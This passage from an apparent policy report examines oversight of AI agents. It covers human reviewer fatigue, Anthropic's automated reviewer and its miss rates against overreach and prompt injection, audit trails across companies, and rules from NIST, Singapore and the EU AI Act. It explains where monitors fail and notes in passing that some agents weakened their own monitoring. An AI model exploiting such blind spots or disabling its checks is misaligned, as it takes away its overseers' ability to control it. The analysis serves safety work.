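| All | 30,000 | 66 | 1,000 |
| One in ten | 3,000 | 7 | 100 |
| Irreversible calls only (0.8%) | 240 | 1 | 8 |

Only the last row looks practical, and it depends on a program that can tell which calls are irreversible. The 0.8% figure comes from Anthropic's customers, and a team that sent emails all day would have a much higher share of irreversible calls. A single reviewer who handled all 240 requests would pass the fiftieth in under 13 minutes. Beyond the fiftieth request, Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands.

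*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more requests to a person can make a system less safe, based on a model of reviewer fatigue rather than a trial with people. Suppose ten dangerous calls occur in a day. A selective filter passes on 40 requests, including eight of the dangerous ones, and a fresh reviewer catches four of those eight. A more cautious filter passes on 400 requests, including all ten dangerous ones, but the tired reviewer catches only one. Yan's results don't support the argument at small scale, since participants who saw ten requests blocked no more than those who saw 18.

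### Automated reviewers and shared errors

Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which the agent can read files and edit them inside the project without review. Most other tool calls go to a second model. This model first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about the calls it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so neither the agent nor text on a hostile web page can persuade it to approve a call. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and involve a person.

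The reviewer also checks work that an orchestrator passes to a subagent. Without this check, the subagent's instructions would look as if they came from the user, even if the orchestrator had made them up.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions:

- It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by the company's own staff. For the 1,000 agents above, that would be about 120 needless blocks an hour. Each usually costs the agent another attempt.
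- It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.
- It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The same could easily happen at the retailer if the clerk writes "please sort out invoice 4471" and a reviewer takes that as permission to give up $600.

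The case for automated review is that it is cheap, does not tire, and did far better than people in the one large comparison. Outside tests partly support this. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, OpenAI's equivalent reviewer cut successful prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's reviewer on, but only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Apollo Research also attacked the reviewer, and later improvements cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%.

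The main objection to automated review is that the reviewer can share the errors of the agent it reviews, especially if both run on similar models. Stein warns that a flaw in a widely used model affects every agent built on it. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer stops the agent from persuading it, but two models with similar training may still misread an instruction in the same way. Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this concern. The reviewer missed agents' real overreaching at three times the rate it missed the artificial leaks, although the set of real cases was small and the two sets contained different kinds of action.

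The objection is a reason to combine different kinds of check, not to return to approving every call by hand. A second model from another developer might make different mistakes, and a fixed rule differs even more from the agent's own model. If the retailer's payment software rejected any invoice for more goods than the warehouse had counted, it would catch the error over the 40 chairs even if every model had missed it. Such checks should run where the agent cannot change them, since some of OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring.

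Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to important live systems. For the retailer, that would mean leaving ledger queries to automatic checks and showing the clerk only the few messages that commit the company to something, with the evidence beside them.

### Reconstructing what happened and on whose authority

Suppose the retailer discovers in March that it accepted the full $6,000 in January. To find out why, it would need records from several programs and two companies:

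| Question | Where the answer should be | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the task? | The application's login record | The retailer |
| What did the orchestrator ask the ledger? | The gateway's log | The retailer |
| Did anyone approve the email, and what did the screen show? | The application's approval record | The retailer or its software supplier |
| Why did the supplier's agent answer 40? | That agent's trace | The supplier |

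Even accurate records can be useless if nobody can match them to each other. The model's provider may be unable to match them either. Anthropic says it cannot reliably link separate requests from its business customers into one agent's session.

Duraphe argues that most companies assume they could reconstruct such a case until an incident forces them to try. In Duraphe's view, MCP has improved access control but lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging, so a company can control exactly which agents may use the ledger and still be unable to show what one of them did there.

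The counterargument is that tracing belongs in other layers. An MCP server has no access to the model's reasoning, the framework's retries or the messages to the supplier's agent, so a log defined by MCP would cover only part of the task. General monitoring standards such as OpenTelemetry already let operators follow a request through many programs, and the July 2026 version of MCP specifies where to put the identifiers these standards use.

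This reply is right about where the recording should happen, but it doesn't answer Duraphe's main complaint. A shared identifier links records but doesn't determine what they contain. If the retailer logs the values in every call and the supplier logs only that a call took place, the two records will match, but nobody will learn where the number 40 came from. Companies need a common minimum record that covers at least the person, the agent, the permission used, the values sent, any approval and the result. This standard doesn't have to be part of MCP. Until it exists, the retailer can write these requirements into its contract with the supplier, along with how long to keep the records and how quickly to hand them over.

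### What developers disclose

A company that buys an agent also depends on what its developer reveals about testing. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, documented 30 leading agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. The developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had an agent-specific system card, a document that sets out tests and risks.

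Developers may have tested their systems without publishing the results. A buyer then has to ask for the results or repeat the tests, and a small retailer is unlikely to do either.

### Binding rules and official advice

Most official texts on agents are advice. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The NIST centre behind it works with companies to build example designs from products already on sale. NIST invited comments until 2 April on how to identify agents, authorise them, audit their actions, limit prompt injection and ensure non-repudiation, which means keeping records good enough that nobody can later deny an action. The paper consists mainly of questions and imposes no duties. NIST also started a wider initiative on agent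 standards in February.

Singapore went further in January 2026 with a governance framework specifically for agents. It advises companies to assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and help users to act responsibly. Both the framework and the NSA's security guidance are voluntary.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duties on logging and human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems to record events automatically and to let people oversee them effectively, including by interrupting them. Companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Under the Act,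 overseers should also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A company that had one employee review 240 requests an hour would have trouble showing that its oversight was effective.

The retailer's invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk, so these duties would not apply to it, but ordinary accounting and data protection law would still apply.

The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. A company that plans around the later dates should check that they apply to its system.

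Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Such a rule would also hurt Anthropic's sales, but the experiments mostly support its argument. Stein proposes that governments monitor which tools agents can use, and tested the idea on payment tools in a trial with the UK's financial authorities. Such monitoring could warn regulators early that agents are starting to move money, but it would not show who had approved a particular payment.
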